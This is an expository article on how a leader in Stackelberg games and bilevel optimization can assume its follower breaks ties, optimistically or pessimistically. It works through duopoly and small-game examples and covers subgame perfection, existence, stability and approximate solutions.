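# Optimistic and Pessimistic Equilibrium Selection in Stackelberg Games, and When a Unique Follower Equilibrium Makes the Choice Irrelevant

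## Leaders, followers and replies that are not unique

A Stackelberg game models a situation in which a leader commits to a decision, and one or more followers observe it and then choose whatever suits them best. It is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a market in which a dominant firm could predict how a smaller rival would react to its output. Researchers have since applied the model to road tolls, electricity markets, contracts between a principal and its agents, and security, where a defender assigns a limited number of guards to targets and an attacker studies the arrangement before striking.

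Analysts usually solve a Stackelberg game by working backwards. They determine how the followers would respond to each possible decision by the leader, then pick the decision whose response leaves the leader best off. This works as long as each decision has one definite response. If a follower has several equally good responses, or several followers can reach more than one equilibrium, the leader's problem is incomplete until they assume which response occurs.

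### The two-stage game

The basic Stackelberg game has one follower. *Regularization and Approximation Methods in Stackelberg Games and Bilevel Optimization* (Caruso, Lignola and Morgan, 2019) sets it out in general form. The leader chooses x from a set X, and the follower sees x and then chooses y from a set Y. The leader's loss is L(x,y), the follower's is f(x,y), and each player minimises their own loss. Economists more often have the players maximise profits, but a profit is a negative loss, so only the sign changes.

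A best reply to x is any y that makes f(x,y) as small as the follower can make it. The reply set S(x) collects all of them:

S(x) = { y in Y : f(x,y) ≤ f(x,z) for every z in Y }

If f(x,y) = (y − x)², for instance, the follower's only best reply is to copy the leader, so S(x) = {x}. If f(x,y) = 0 for all x and y, every reply is optimal and S(x) = Y. The definition of S(x) does not involve the leader's cost L, so it gives the follower no reason to choose among the members of S(x) according to their effect on the leader.

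### The duopoly, where the reply is unique

Two firms sell the same good. Firm 1 leads and brings x units to market; firm 2 sees this and brings y. Each unit costs c to make. The price is a − b(x + y), or zero if that expression is negative, with b positive and c between 0 and a. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025), in *Bilevel Programming Problems*, write the game as one of minimising losses, and in that form, as long as the price is positive, the two costs are

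L(x,y) = cx − x(a − b(x + y))

f(x,y) = cy − y(a − b(x + y)) = by² − (a − c − bx)y

Take the follower first. Once the leader has chosen x, the follower's cost is a quadratic in y that opens upwards, and its slope, 2by − (a − c − bx), equals zero at exactly one point. The best reply is therefore

y(x) = (a − c − bx)/2b

as long as x is below (a − c)/b. Above that level the leader's output alone has already pushed the price below the cost of production, and firm 2 makes nothing. Putting y(x) into the leader's cost gives L(x, y(x)) = −x(a − c − bx)/2, which is lowest at x = (a − c)/2b. The follower answers with (a − c)/4b. The leader ends with a cost of −(a − c)²/8b and the follower with −(a − c)²/16b.

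With a = 10, b = 1 and c = 2, the leader makes 4 units and the follower 2. The price is 4, and the firms' costs are −8 and −4, or profits of 8 and 4. If the firms had chosen simultaneously, as in Antoine Augustin Cournot's older model, each would have made 8/3 units and earned about 7.1. Moving first therefore raises the leader's profit by only about 0.9 and lowers the follower's by about 3.1. Salas (2024) works through both models in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*.

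The leader's advantage depends on its being unable to change its decision. Once the follower has put 2 units on the market, firm 1 could raise its profit from 8 to 9 by cutting its output from 4 units to 3. A follower who expected that cut would have produced more than 2 units. In these models, "commits" therefore means that the leader's decision binds it before the follower moves.

The backward calculation went smoothly because of the shape of the follower's cost. A function g is convex if the straight chord between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and strictly convex if the chord lies strictly above the graph everywhere between its endpoints. In the notation that Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex functions*, use, strict convexity means

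g(θy + (1 − θ)z) < θg(y) + (1 − θ)g(z)

for any two different points y and z and any θ between 0 and 1, while plain convexity allows equality. The function y² is strictly convex. A straight line is convex but not strictly so, since the chord and the graph coincide. The follower's cost in the duopoly is strictly convex in y for as long as the price is positive, and a strictly convex function cannot reach its minimum at two different points. A merely convex function can. The function that equals |y| − 1 outside the interval from −1 to 1, and zero inside it, has a flat floor two units wide.

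### Threats and subgame perfection

Game theory calls the solution found by working backwards a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a kind of Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can lower their own cost by changing strategy alone. Two oncoming drivers who both keep left are in equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would risk a crash. In the two-stage game, the follower's strategy is a rule φ that specifies a reply φ(x) to every x the leader might choose.

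Nash equilibrium alone does not rule out empty threats. In the numerical duopoly, suppose firm 2 announces that it will make 8/3 units if firm 1 does the same, and 8 units otherwise. Firm 1 then earns zero or less at any output other than 8/3, so 8/3 is its best choice. Firm 2's reply of 8/3 is also optimal, so firm 1's output and firm 2's rule form a Nash equilibrium. But if firm 1 made 4 units, firm 2 would lose 16 by carrying out its threat, when it could earn 4 by making 2 units.

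Reinhard Selten addressed this problem with subgame perfection, an idea he traces to his 1965 paper in his Nobel lecture, *Multistage Game Models and Delay Supergames* (1994). He calls an equilibrium subgame perfect if it induces an equilibrium on every subgame, a subgame being what remains of the game from some point onwards. According to the abstract of *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, the purpose was to exclude equilibria that prescribe disequilibrium behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches. In the two-stage game, φ(x) must belong to S(x) for every x, including those the leader never picks, and the leader's decision must minimise L(x, φ(x)). In the duopoly, only x = (a − c)/2b together with the reply rule y(x) above satisfies both conditions.

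### One follower, several optimal replies

In a variant of this example, a public agency instead buys whatever firm 2 makes, up to 4 units, at a price of exactly c, and puts the goods on the same market as before. The follower's cost is then cy − cy = 0 for every y between 0 and 4, so S(x) = [0, 4] for every x. The leader still sells at the market price, and its cost still depends on y.

With the same numbers as before, a leader who makes 4 units has a cost of 4(y − 4), which is −16 if the follower makes nothing and 0 if it makes 4 units. A leader who makes 2 units has a cost between −12 and −4. The best case is better at 4 units, but the worst case is worse, and the description of the game doesn't determine which output the leader should prefer. L(x, y(x)) is now a range for each x, so "the leader minimises its cost" no longer has a definite answer.

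The choice between optimistic and pessimistic selection can matter even if the follower is indifferent at only one leader decision. In an example from Salas, the leader chooses x to minimize |x| + y, and the follower then chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimize −xy. The follower's only best reply is y = 0 when x is negative and y = 1 when x is positive. At x = 0 every y is optimal, so the leader's objective value can be anything from 0 to 1. The leader would choose x = 0 if it could count on the follower to reply with y = 0.

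Leaders often have reason to create such ties, so I think they deserve more attention than coincidences that a small disturbance would remove. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, describes a plaintiff who makes a take-it-or-leave-it settlement offer. If a trial would cost the defendant a total of 5 in expected damages and legal fees, the plaintiff's most profitable demand is 5, and at 5 the defendant is indifferent between paying and going to court. Subsidies can also create ties. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, describe a policy model in which a government pays farmers who keep their fertiliser use within a set range, so that they earn the same net profit as before. If the payment exactly matches the forgone profit, a farmer in the model has no reason to prefer the lower dose.

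A tie among the follower's best replies does not affect the leader if the leader's cost is the same at every member of S(x). This is always so in a zero-sum game with one follower, where L = −f, because replies that tie for the follower also tie for the leader.

Optimization specialists study the same structure as bilevel optimization, the subject of Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt's textbook *Linear and Mixed-Integer Bilevel Optimization* (2026). They call the leader's problem the upper level and the follower's the lower level, and write the whole as minimising L(x,y) over x, subject to y being in S(x). The follower can be a real opponent or just the leader's model of how some system will react. The same ambiguity arises, and Pujara and Sinha, as well as Som and colleagues, flag it by putting quotation marks around the leader's "minimise". *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium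 Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a strong Stackelberg problem, in which the leader expects the most favourable response, from a weak one, in which the leader expects the least favourable.

One might hope that subgame perfection would pick out a reply, since it was so effective against empty threats. It does not, because any rule that selects from S(x) satisfies Selten's condition on the follower. Caruso and colleagues use a small game to show this. The leader chooses T or B, the follower chooses Q or R, and the follower pays 0 in every case. The leader pays 2 at (T,Q), 3 at (T,R), 1 at (B,Q) and 4 at (B,R). The follower has four possible rules, and each one is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium:

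| Follower's reply to T | Follower's reply to B | Leader's best choice | Leader pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | T | 3 |
| Q | R | T | 2 |
| Q | Q | B | 1 |
| R | Q | B | 1 |

Both of the leader's actions are therefore consistent with perfectly rational play by everyone.

### Several followers, several equilibria

Multiplicity can also arise when no player is indifferent. Suppose there are n followers, and follower i chooses y_i and incurs loss f_i(x,y), where y = (y_1, …, y_n). After the leader moves, the followers play a game among themselves. The usual assumption is that they know the leader's choice and decide simultaneously without communicating, rather than, for example, taking turns or cooperating. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) adopts this assumption. The follower equilibrium set E(x) contains every Nash equilibrium of the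 followers' game and replaces the set S(x) used with one follower.

In a game with two followers, a city sets a road toll, and two haulage firms then each choose a depot, north or south. If both go north, each pays 1. If both go south, each pays 2. If they split up, they cannot share facilities and each pays 5. The city pays 10 if both go north and 0 if both go south. Both outcomes in which the firms choose the same depot are equilibria, since a firm that moved alone would pay 5 instead of 1 in the north or 2 in the south.

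In a third equilibrium, the hauliers randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's available actions, which are called pure strategies. If each haulier goes north with probability 3/7, the other has an expected cost of 23/7, or about 3.3, at either depot and has no reason to change. A leader can also commit to a mixed strategy, in which case x is a list of probabilities and L is an expected cost. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that a game with finitely many players and pure strategies always has an equilibrium if players may mix. Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) point out in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* that such a game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies.

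Nash also observed that two equilibria of the same game can give the players different payoffs, except in two-person zero-sum games. A single follower with tied replies, by contrast, gets the same payoff from each, so it loses nothing by choosing the one the leader prefers. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, consider it reasonable to assume that one indifferent follower will do this, but not that several followers will, because the leader's preferred equilibrium may be worse for all of them than another. The hauliers are in this position, since the city wants them in the south and both would rather be in the north.

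The two situations also respond differently to small changes in the leader's decision. In Salas's example, the leader can move from x = 0 to x = −0.01, which makes y = 0 the only optimal reply, at a loss of 0.01 to the leader. This does not work in the duopoly with the public buyer, because x has no effect on the follower's cost there. In the hauliers' case, a firm that leaves either depot on its own raises its cost by at least 3, so both equilibria remain under a toll that shifts each of the firms' costs by less than 1. Strict convexity rules out ties in each follower's own problem, but several followers with strictly convex costs can still have more than one equilibrium among them.

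## The optimistic and the pessimistic assumption

The usual way to make the leader's problem definite is to assume how the follower breaks ties. An optimistic leader assumes the follower will choose the tied reply with the lowest objective value for the leader, and a pessimistic leader assumes the follower will choose the one with the highest. Either assumption gives each decision a single value, so the leader has an ordinary minimisation problem, but the two problems can have different solutions.

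### Two problems for the leader

Take any x for which S(x) has at least one member, and let

L_o(x) = inf { L(x,y) : y in S(x) }

L_p(x) = sup { L(x,y) : y in S(x) }

The infimum (inf) of a set of numbers is its minimum if it has one, and otherwise the value that its members approach from above without reaching. The supremum (sup) is the maximum if there is one, and otherwise the value that the members approach from below without reaching. An optimistic solution is an x that minimises L_o, and the optimistic value V_o is the infimum of L_o over X. Pessimistic solutions and the pessimistic value V_p are defined in the same way, with L_p in place of L_o. With several followers, E(x) replaces S(x) and the rest stays the same.

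If the follower has no best reply to some x, the optimistic leader's cost there is the infimum of an empty set, which is +∞ by convention, so a cost-minimising leader avoids x. The pessimistic leader's cost is the supremum of an empty set, −∞, which would make x appear optimal. Salas therefore explicitly restricts the pessimistic leader to decisions that have at least one best reply.

Many authors write the optimistic problem as a single minimisation of L(x,y) over pairs (x,y) with y in S(x). Formally, the leader then chooses both x and y, but y must be one of the follower's best replies to x, so the leader only breaks ties between them.

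The selection gap at x is G(x) = L_p(x) − L_o(x). It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all best replies to x give the leader the same cost. Since V_o ≤ L_o(x) ≤ L_p(x) for every x, V_o is a lower bound on L_p. V_p is the greatest lower bound on L_p, so V_o ≤ V_p.

The gap at an optimistic solution x_o also limits how far apart the two values can be, since V_p ≤ L_p(x_o) = V_o + G(x_o). If the gap at x_o is zero, x_o solves both problems, however large the gaps are elsewhere. The two values can also be equal when the gap at x_o is positive. In Salas's example, the leader minimises |x| + y and the follower minimises −xy with y between 0 and 1. The gap at the optimistic solution x = 0 is 1, yet both values are 0. A pessimistic leader can bring its objective value as close to 0 as it likes by choosing x slightly below zero, but it can never reach 0, so no pessimistic solution exists.

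### The game with two actions

The small game from Caruso and colleagues, in which the follower pays 0 whatever happens, shows the assumptions pulling apart.

| Leader's action | Cost if follower plays Q | Cost if follower plays R | L_o | L_p | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The optimist plays B and expects a loss of 1. The pessimist plays T and is guaranteed a loss of no more than 3. The two values differ by 2, which is within the limit of 3 set by the gap at B.

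If the optimistic leader plays B and the follower responds with R, the leader's cost is 4, whereas T would have cost 3. If the pessimistic leader plays T and the follower responds with Q, the leader's cost is 2, whereas B would have cost 1. Either wrong guess raises the leader's cost by 1, so the leader's costs alone give it no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

### The game on an interval

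In a second example from the same source, the leader picks x between −2 and 2 and the follower picks y between −1 and 1. The leader's cost is L(x,y) = −x − y, so it wants both numbers to be large. The follower's cost is

f(x,y) = (x + 7/4)y if x < −7/4

f(x,y) = 0 if −7/4 ≤ x < 7/4

f(x,y) = (x − 7/4)y if x ≥ 7/4

Below −7/4, the coefficient of y is negative, so the follower's only best reply is y = 1. Above 7/4, the coefficient is positive and the only best reply is y = −1. From −7/4 to 7/4 inclusive, all replies are equally good for the follower.

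The optimistic leader expects y = 1 at every x up to and including 7/4, so its cost there is −x − 1, which falls to −11/4 at x = 7/4. Beyond that point the follower switches to y = −1, and the leader's cost jumps up by 2, then falls only to −1 at x = 2. The optimistic solution is therefore x = 7/4, with value −11/4. The pessimistic leader expects y = −1 wherever the follower's replies tie, so its cost is −x + 1 from x = −7/4 upwards, with a minimum of −1 at x = 2. Choosing an x below −7/4 would guarantee y = 1, but the leader's cost would exceed 3/4. The pessimistic solution is therefore x = 2, with value −1.

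An optimist who plays 7/4 and meets the worst reply ends with −3/4, which is 1/4 worse than the pessimist's −1. If the follower replies with y = 1, the optimist is better off by 7/4. To play 2, a leader would need to be very confident that the follower will be unhelpful, or care a great deal about avoiding the possible loss of 1/4.

### How pessimism differs from maximin play

The pessimistic assumption differs from maximin play, though people sometimes equate the two. A maximin player maximises its worst payoff over all of its opponent's actions, so a maximin leader with cost L minimises the highest value of L(x,y) over all y in Y. A pessimistic leader takes the highest value only over S(x), because its follower minimises its own cost first and harms the leader only when choosing among equally good responses.

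The pessimistic leader and the maximin leader make the same choice in both examples so far, so neither example shows how they differ. Suppose that in the game with T and B the follower has a third reply, Z, which costs the follower 1 instead of 0. The leader's cost is 9 if Z follows T and 5 if Z follows B. A maximin leader compares these worst cases and plays B. The pessimist ignores Z, since a follower who minimises its own cost won't use it, and still plays T. The optimist also plays B, but because it expects the follower to break ties in the leader's favour.

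In the duopoly with a = 10, b = 1 and c = 2, a maximin firm 1 would produce no output, because firm 2 could produce enough to drive the price to zero and leave firm 1 with a loss of 2 on every unit. But firm 2 would lose money by doing so, and its only best reply to an output of 4 is 2 units. A pessimistic firm 1 therefore makes 4 units and earns 8, just as an optimistic one does.

Because S(x) is part of Y, the maximin leader's guaranteed cost is never below the pessimistic value. The optimistic, pessimistic and maximin values coincide in a zero-sum game, where the follower's best replies are exactly those that maximize the leader's cost. Alj, Breton and Haurie (1988), in *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games*, found that their Stackelberg equilibrium for dynamic games likewise becomes a maximin equilibrium in the zero-sum case.

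### Both assumptions within subgame perfection

An optimistic or pessimistic solution specifies only the leader's decision, whereas a subgame perfect equilibrium also specifies the follower's reply rule φ. For the pessimistic case, let φ(x) be a member of S(x) that is worst for the leader. The leader then gets L_p(x) for each x, so its best choice against this rule is a pessimistic solution. Similarly, if φ(x) is a member of S(x) that is best for the leader, the leader's best choice is an optimistic solution. In the game with T and B, the follower always replies R under the pessimistic rule and Q under the optimistic rule.

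This construction requires the best or worst reply to exist. Som and colleagues give a game in which the best reply doesn't. The leader chooses x between 0 and 1 and has cost x − y. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent among all y from 0 up to but not including 1, and at any positive x it replies with y = 1. Taken as an infimum, the optimistic cost is x − 1 for every x, so x = 0 minimises it. But no reply to x = 0 gives the leader a cost of −1, and whatever the follower replies there, some small positive x is better for the leader. The game therefore has no subgame perfect equilibrium.

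Where the construction works, other equilibria usually remain. In one equilibrium of the game with T and B, the leader plays T at a cost of 2, which differs from the cost under either assumption. In the interval game, if the follower always breaks ties by choosing y = 0, the leader chooses x = 7/4 at a cost of −7/4.

Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri (2026), in *A characterization of subgame perfect equilibria in single-leader multi-follower games*, worked out exactly which outcomes are possible. Their players maximise payoffs. With the signs reversed, their theorem is that a pair (x,y) is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium if and only if y is a rational response to x and

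V_o ≤ L(x,y) ≤ V_p

The condition is necessary because no rational response can bring the leader's cost below V_o, and a leader whose cost exceeds V_p could reduce it by switching to a decision with a lower worst-case cost. It is sufficient because, for any pair (x, y) that satisfies it, the followers can answer x with y and every other decision with the response that is worst for the leader. Any other decision then costs the leader at least V_p, so the leader has no reason to switch. The theorem assumes continuous costs, compact sets of actions and a convexity condition on the followers' problems, but the argument also works when every player has finitely many actions. In the game with T and B, the condition allows leader costs of 1, 2 and 3 and excludes only (B,R), where the leader's cost is 4.

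The two assumptions therefore mark the ends of what subgame perfection allows. An example in the same article shows that a decision recommended by both can still be wrong for some equilibrium selections between them. A leader chooses M or N, and two followers then settle on one of two equilibria, labelled α and β here. Subtracting each payoff from 3 gives the leader a cost of 3 at (M,α), 1 at (M,β), 0 at (N,α) and 2 at (N,β). The optimist compares the lowest costs, 1 for M and 0 for N, and plays N. The pessimist compares the highest costs, 3 for M and 2 for N, and also plays N. Yet if the followers settle on β whatever the leader does, M costs 1 and N costs 2, so the leader should play M.

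### The case for expecting a helpful follower

The follower's cost function f doesn't determine how the follower breaks ties, so any tie-breaking rule has to be justified on other grounds. The most common justification is cooperation, since an indifferent follower can help the leader at no cost to itself. But it can also harm the leader at no cost, and indifference gives it no more reason to help than to harm. A follower who cared about the leader's costs would also give up a little of its own money to lower them, and f should then include that concern. Cooperation only at exact ties requires goodwill so weak that even the smallest private cost outweighs it. A subsidiary carrying out its parent company's wishes may come close to this, but a household probably doesn't. Buchholtzer and De Lara (2025), in *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling*, describe an electricity supplier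 who sets peak and off-peak prices at the start of the year, after which a consumer decides each day how much to use. If the prices exactly compensate the consumer for the inconvenience of doing its washing at night, an optimistic supplier assumes that the consumer will do so.

Side payments give the optimist a better argument. In the game with T and B, the leader could play B and promise the follower 0.01 for answering with Q. Q would then be the follower's only best reply, and the leader would pay 1.01. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies leaders who can commit to such payments as well as to a strategy. But a leader who can do this is playing a different game, with more possible commitments, so the model should include the payments. The payments also work only if the leader can observe the reply,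 the follower believes the promise, and the follower doesn't hold out for a larger share of the 3 that its choice is worth to the leader.

Persuasion is a weaker justification for the optimistic assumption. A leader can announce that it expects Q after B, and an indifferent follower loses nothing by going along. But the follower may have a reason to make its own announcement. Suppose its costs were 0 after T and 1 after B, whatever it replied. It would still be indifferent between its replies, and an optimistic leader would still play B, but the follower would now prefer T. If it let the leader know that it would answer T with Q and B with R, the leader would play T. Firm 2's threat in the duopoly was empty because carrying it out meant a loss of 16. Here the follower loses nothing by carrying out its threat, so the threat is consistent with subgame perfection.

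Som and colleagues observe that optimization specialists have favoured the optimistic assumption because it is simpler to handle, while the pessimistic one is more common in game theory. *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (2023) also describes the optimistic assumption as the one more often treated as standard in the literature. The assumption's convenience and popularity are not evidence about how followers behave.

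### The case for preparing for the worst

The pessimistic assumption makes the most sense as a guarantee, which was its original purpose. Leitmann (1978), in *On generalized Stackelberg strategies*, looked for a decision that guarantees an upper bound on the leader's cost, whichever of its rational responses the follower chooses. A leader can want this guarantee without any particular belief about the follower's motives.

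The pessimistic assumption resembles robust optimization, in which a planner who doesn't know some quantity chooses the decision with the least bad worst case. Here the unknown quantity is the follower's choice among tied best replies. The leader's decision changes the set of possible replies, whereas the standard robust problem has a fixed set of possibilities. At x = 2 in the interval game, for example, the follower has only one best reply, so the leader faces no uncertainty about the reply.

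Pessimism protects the leader only against ties among the follower's best replies. The guarantee depends on the leader knowing the follower's costs exactly and on the follower minimising them exactly. In the game with the extra reply Z, a pessimistic leader plays T to keep its cost to at most 3. If it has misjudged the follower, and Z is actually the follower's lowest-cost reply to T, the leader's cost is 9.

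A second argument for the pessimistic assumption is that the follower may bear the leader ill will. *A Survey on Bilevel Optimization Under Uncertainty*, by Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt, treats the pessimistic problem as the extreme case in which the leader knows that the follower will play against it. In the duopoly with the public buyer, for example, firm 2 earns nothing however much it produces, so it might well choose 4 units to weaken firm 1. But it would be odd for a follower to act on spite, or on goodwill, only when it is exactly indifferent. A rival who wanted to hurt firm 1 would presumably give up some profit to do it. The leader should then change f to reflect that, which may well remove the tie.

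The remaining argument for pessimism is that the leader doesn't know how the follower breaks ties. It is the least convincing of the three, because not knowing this is no reason to be certain that the follower breaks ties in the worst way for the leader. A leader in the interval game who thought all replies between −1 and 1 equally likely would expect a cost of −7/4 at x = 7/4, and choosing the pessimistic x = 2 instead would raise its expected cost by 3/4. That increase is justified only if the leader has some special reason to care about the worst case, such as a budget it must not overrun.

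Beck and her co-authors sensibly leave the choice of model to the application, but the two assumptions need different justifications. An optimistic leader needs some reason to think that the follower will choose the favourable reply, such as a payment or a shared interest. A pessimistic leader needs a reason to value a bound on its costs, and needs to know the follower's problem well enough for the bound to hold.

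### Where the names come from

Leitmann called his pessimistic solution a "generalized" Stackelberg strategy because it extended Stackelberg's concept to followers with more than one rational response. He also applied it to one leader with many followers. According to Caruso, Lignola and Morgan, the words "weak" and "strong" go back to the 1988 article on dynamic games by Alj and colleagues. Other authors credit a 1996 article by Pierre Loridan and Jacqueline Morgan. The labels can mislead a newcomer, since the weak, or pessimistic, solution is the one that comes with a guarantee.

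A pessimistic equilibrium consists of the leader's decision and the follower's reply, but definitions differ on which replies qualify. Leitmann required the follower's best reply that is worst for the leader. A widely used definition from a book by Başar and Olsder accepts any best reply to the pessimistic decision. In the game with T and B, (T,R) is a pessimistic equilibrium under both definitions, while (T,Q), where the leader pays 2 instead of 3, qualifies only under the second.

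## Existence, stability and computation under the two assumptions

In Salas's example, the optimistic problem had a solution and the pessimistic one did not. More generally, if both players choose from compact sets (in Euclidean space, closed and bounded sets) and both costs are continuous, the optimistic problem always has a solution, but the pessimistic problem may have none because of how S(x) changes with x.

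### How the reply set changes with x

A small change in the leader's action x can add replies to the follower's best-reply set S(x) or remove them. S is upper semicontinuous at x if every best reply to an action near x is close to some reply in S(x). When Y is compact, this means that if x_n converges to x and best replies y_n to x_n converge to y, then y is a best reply to x. S is lower semicontinuous at x if every reply in S(x) is still close to some best reply after a small change in x. Equivalently, for every y in S(x) and every sequence x_n converging to x, there are best replies to x_n that converge to y.

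Continuity of f makes the follower's best-reply set upper semicontinuous in x, but not necessarily lower semicontinuous. For upper semicontinuity, suppose y_n is a best reply to x_n, with x_n → x and y_n → y. Then f(x_n,y_n) ≤ f(x_n,z) for every z in Y, and taking limits gives f(x,y) ≤ f(x,z). Lower semicontinuity fails when f(x,y) = −xy and Y = [−1,1]. The reply y = 0 is optimal at x = 0, but the only best reply is 1 when x > 0 and −1 when x < 0, so best replies at nonzero x do not approach 0 as x → 0.

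Ordinary functions can also be lower semicontinuous. A function φ has this property if, whenever points x_n converge to x and the values φ(x_n) converge, φ(x) is at most the limit of those values. The graph may drop at a single point but may not jump up there. This matters to a leader who minimises φ, because a lower semicontinuous function on a compact set attains its minimum. Any sequence in the set along which φ approaches its infimum has a subsequence that converges to a point x in the set, and φ(x) cannot be above the infimum.

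### The maximum theorem and a game without a pessimistic solution

Suppose L is continuous. By Berge's maximum theorem, the leader's optimistic cost L_o is lower semicontinuous if the reply set S is upper semicontinuous with nonempty compact values, and the pessimistic cost L_p is lower semicontinuous if S is lower semicontinuous. Continuity of f guarantees only that S is upper semicontinuous, so it ensures lower semicontinuity of L_o but not of L_p.

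An optimistic solution can be found as a limit. Let x_n be decisions whose optimistic costs approach V_o, and let y_n be the member of S(x_n) that is best for the leader. Some subsequence of the pairs (x_n,y_n) converges to a pair (x,y). By upper semicontinuity y is a best reply to x, and by continuity L(x,y) = V_o, so x is an optimistic solution. The same argument can fail for the pessimistic problem, where y_n is the member of S(x_n) that is worst for the leader. The limit y is still a best reply to x, but S(x) may also contain a worse reply that no best reply to x_n comes near, and then L_p(x) can be far above V_p.

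This happens in an example from Caruso and colleagues, where both players choose numbers between −1 and 1, the leader's cost is L(x,y) = −x + y, and the follower's is f(x,y) = −xy.

| Leader's choice | Best replies | L_o(x) | L_p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | −1 only | −x − 1 | −x − 1 |
| x = 0 | everything from −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x > 0 | 1 only | −x + 1 | −x + 1 |

The optimistic and pessimistic values are both −1. The optimistic leader attains this value at x = 0, where it expects the reply −1. The pessimistic leader expects the reply 1 there, which gives a cost of 1, so it chooses x slightly below 0, where the follower's only best reply is −1. Its cost is −0.9 at x = −0.1 and −0.99 at x = −0.01, so it can get arbitrarily close to V_p = −1, but no x attains it.

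A pessimistic solution still often exists. In the duopoly with the public buyer, S(x) is the interval from 0 to 4 for every x, so no reply ever vanishes, and the pessimist's best output is 2 units. In the interval game, replies vanish on one side of −7/4 and on one side of 7/4, but the pessimist's best choice is x = 2, away from both. Whether a solution exists can also depend on the size of X. *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (Stein and Zemkoho, 2026) gives an example with L(x,y) = x + y and f(x,y) = xy, where y lies between 0 and 1 and x lies between some negative number ξ and 1. Here L_p(x) is x + 1 for x ≤ 0 and x for x > 0. If ξ is −1 or lower, x = ξ is a solution. If ξ is −1/2, L_p(ξ) is 1/2, but L_p(x) is close to 0 for small positive x, so the leader can approach 0 but cannot reach it.

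If the follower has exactly one best reply to every x, upper semicontinuity makes that reply a continuous function of x, so the pessimistic problem is also guaranteed to have a solution.

### Small changes in the follower's cost

The optimistic assumption makes it easier to guarantee that a solution exists, but neither assumption guarantees a value that is stable under small changes to the game. Caruso and colleagues illustrate the instability with two games in which the follower is indifferent before the change.

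In the game for the pessimist, both players choose between −1 and 1, with L(x,y) = x + y and f(x,y) = 0. The pessimist plays x = −1 and assumes the follower will reply y = 1, so the pessimistic value is 0. Suppose we add y/n to the follower's cost and 1/n to the leader's. For every n, the follower's only best reply is then y = −1, and the pessimistic value is −2 + 1/n. As n grows, the changes to the costs tend to 0, but the pessimistic value tends to −2 instead of 0.

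In the example for the optimistic case, both players choose between 0 and 1, the leader's cost is L(x,y) = x − y + 1, and the follower's cost is f(x,y) = x. Since the follower's cost doesn't depend on y, the optimistic leader expects y = 1, plays x = 0, and has a value of 0. Adding y/n to the follower's cost makes y = 0 the only best reply, and the optimistic value becomes 1 for every n.

In both games the extra cost breaks the tie the opposite way from what the leader assumed, so the limit is the optimistic value, −2, in the game with the pessimist and the pessimistic value, 1, in the game with the optimist. The leader's decision can also jump. If the public buyer in the duopoly pays firm 2 one cent per unit less than its production cost, firm 2 produces nothing, and firm 1 should produce 4 units at a cost of −16. If the buyer pays one cent more than the production cost, firm 2 produces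 4 units, and firm 1 should produce 2 at a cost of −4.

However, each value can jump in only one direction. *Lower Stackelberg equilibria* (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2024) collects results by Pierre Loridan, Maria Beatrice Lignola and Jacqueline Morgan on games whose costs converge continuously to those of an original game, meaning that L_n(x_n,y_n) tends to L(x,y) whenever (x_n,y_n) tends to (x,y), and likewise for f. On compact sets, the limiting pessimistic values of these games are no higher than V_p, and the limiting optimistic values are no lower than V_o.

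This is a point in favour of pessimism. For a fixed decision x, as the alteration shrinks, the follower's replies can converge only to members of S(x), all of which cost the leader at most L_p(x). The pessimistic guarantee therefore nearly holds in every game close enough to the original, while the optimistic cost may be unattainable in games arbitrarily close to it. But how close the game must be depends on x. In the game with L = −x + y, the decision x = −0.01 guarantees a cost of −0.99. If the leader has overlooked a term −0.02y in the follower's cost, the follower replies with 1 instead of −1, and the leader's cost is 1.01.

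### Approximate solutions

One way to restore existence is to assume that the follower may choose any nearly optimal reply. For a tolerance ε > 0, let S_ε(x) be the set of replies y whose cost to the follower is within ε of the minimum. In the approximate pessimistic problem, the leader chooses x to minimise its worst cost over S_ε(x) instead of S(x).

This works because a tolerance stops replies from vanishing abruptly. If f(x, y) is strictly less than the follower's minimum at x plus ε, then by continuity the same holds at every x′ close to x. The set of replies that satisfy the strict inequality is therefore lower semicontinuous, as the maximum theorem requires in the pessimistic case. A reply exactly on the boundary of the tolerance could still vanish, but if f is convex in y, there are replies arbitrarily close to it that satisfy the strict inequality. Loridan and Morgan proved existence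 for both versions, according to the survey by Caruso, Lignola and Morgan, assuming convexity only for the one that includes the boundary. They also showed that the approximate values converge to V_p as ε tends to zero.

In the game with L = −x + y and f = −xy, the whole calculation takes a few lines. For negative x, a reply y is within ε of optimal if |x|y ≤ −|x| + ε, so the worst one is y = −1 + ε/|x|, or 1 if that number exceeds 1. As long as |x| is at least ε/2, the leader's worst cost is

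|x| − 1 + ε/|x|

and it is smallest at x = −√ε, where it equals −1 + 2√ε. With ε = 0.0001 the leader plays −0.01 and has a worst cost of −0.98. As ε shrinks, the solutions move to x = 0 and the values to −1.

The limit of these solutions, x = 0, is known as a viscosity solution and serves as a surrogate solution of the original problem. A pessimistic leader should play one of the solutions approaching this limit rather than the limit itself, since L_p(0) = 1.

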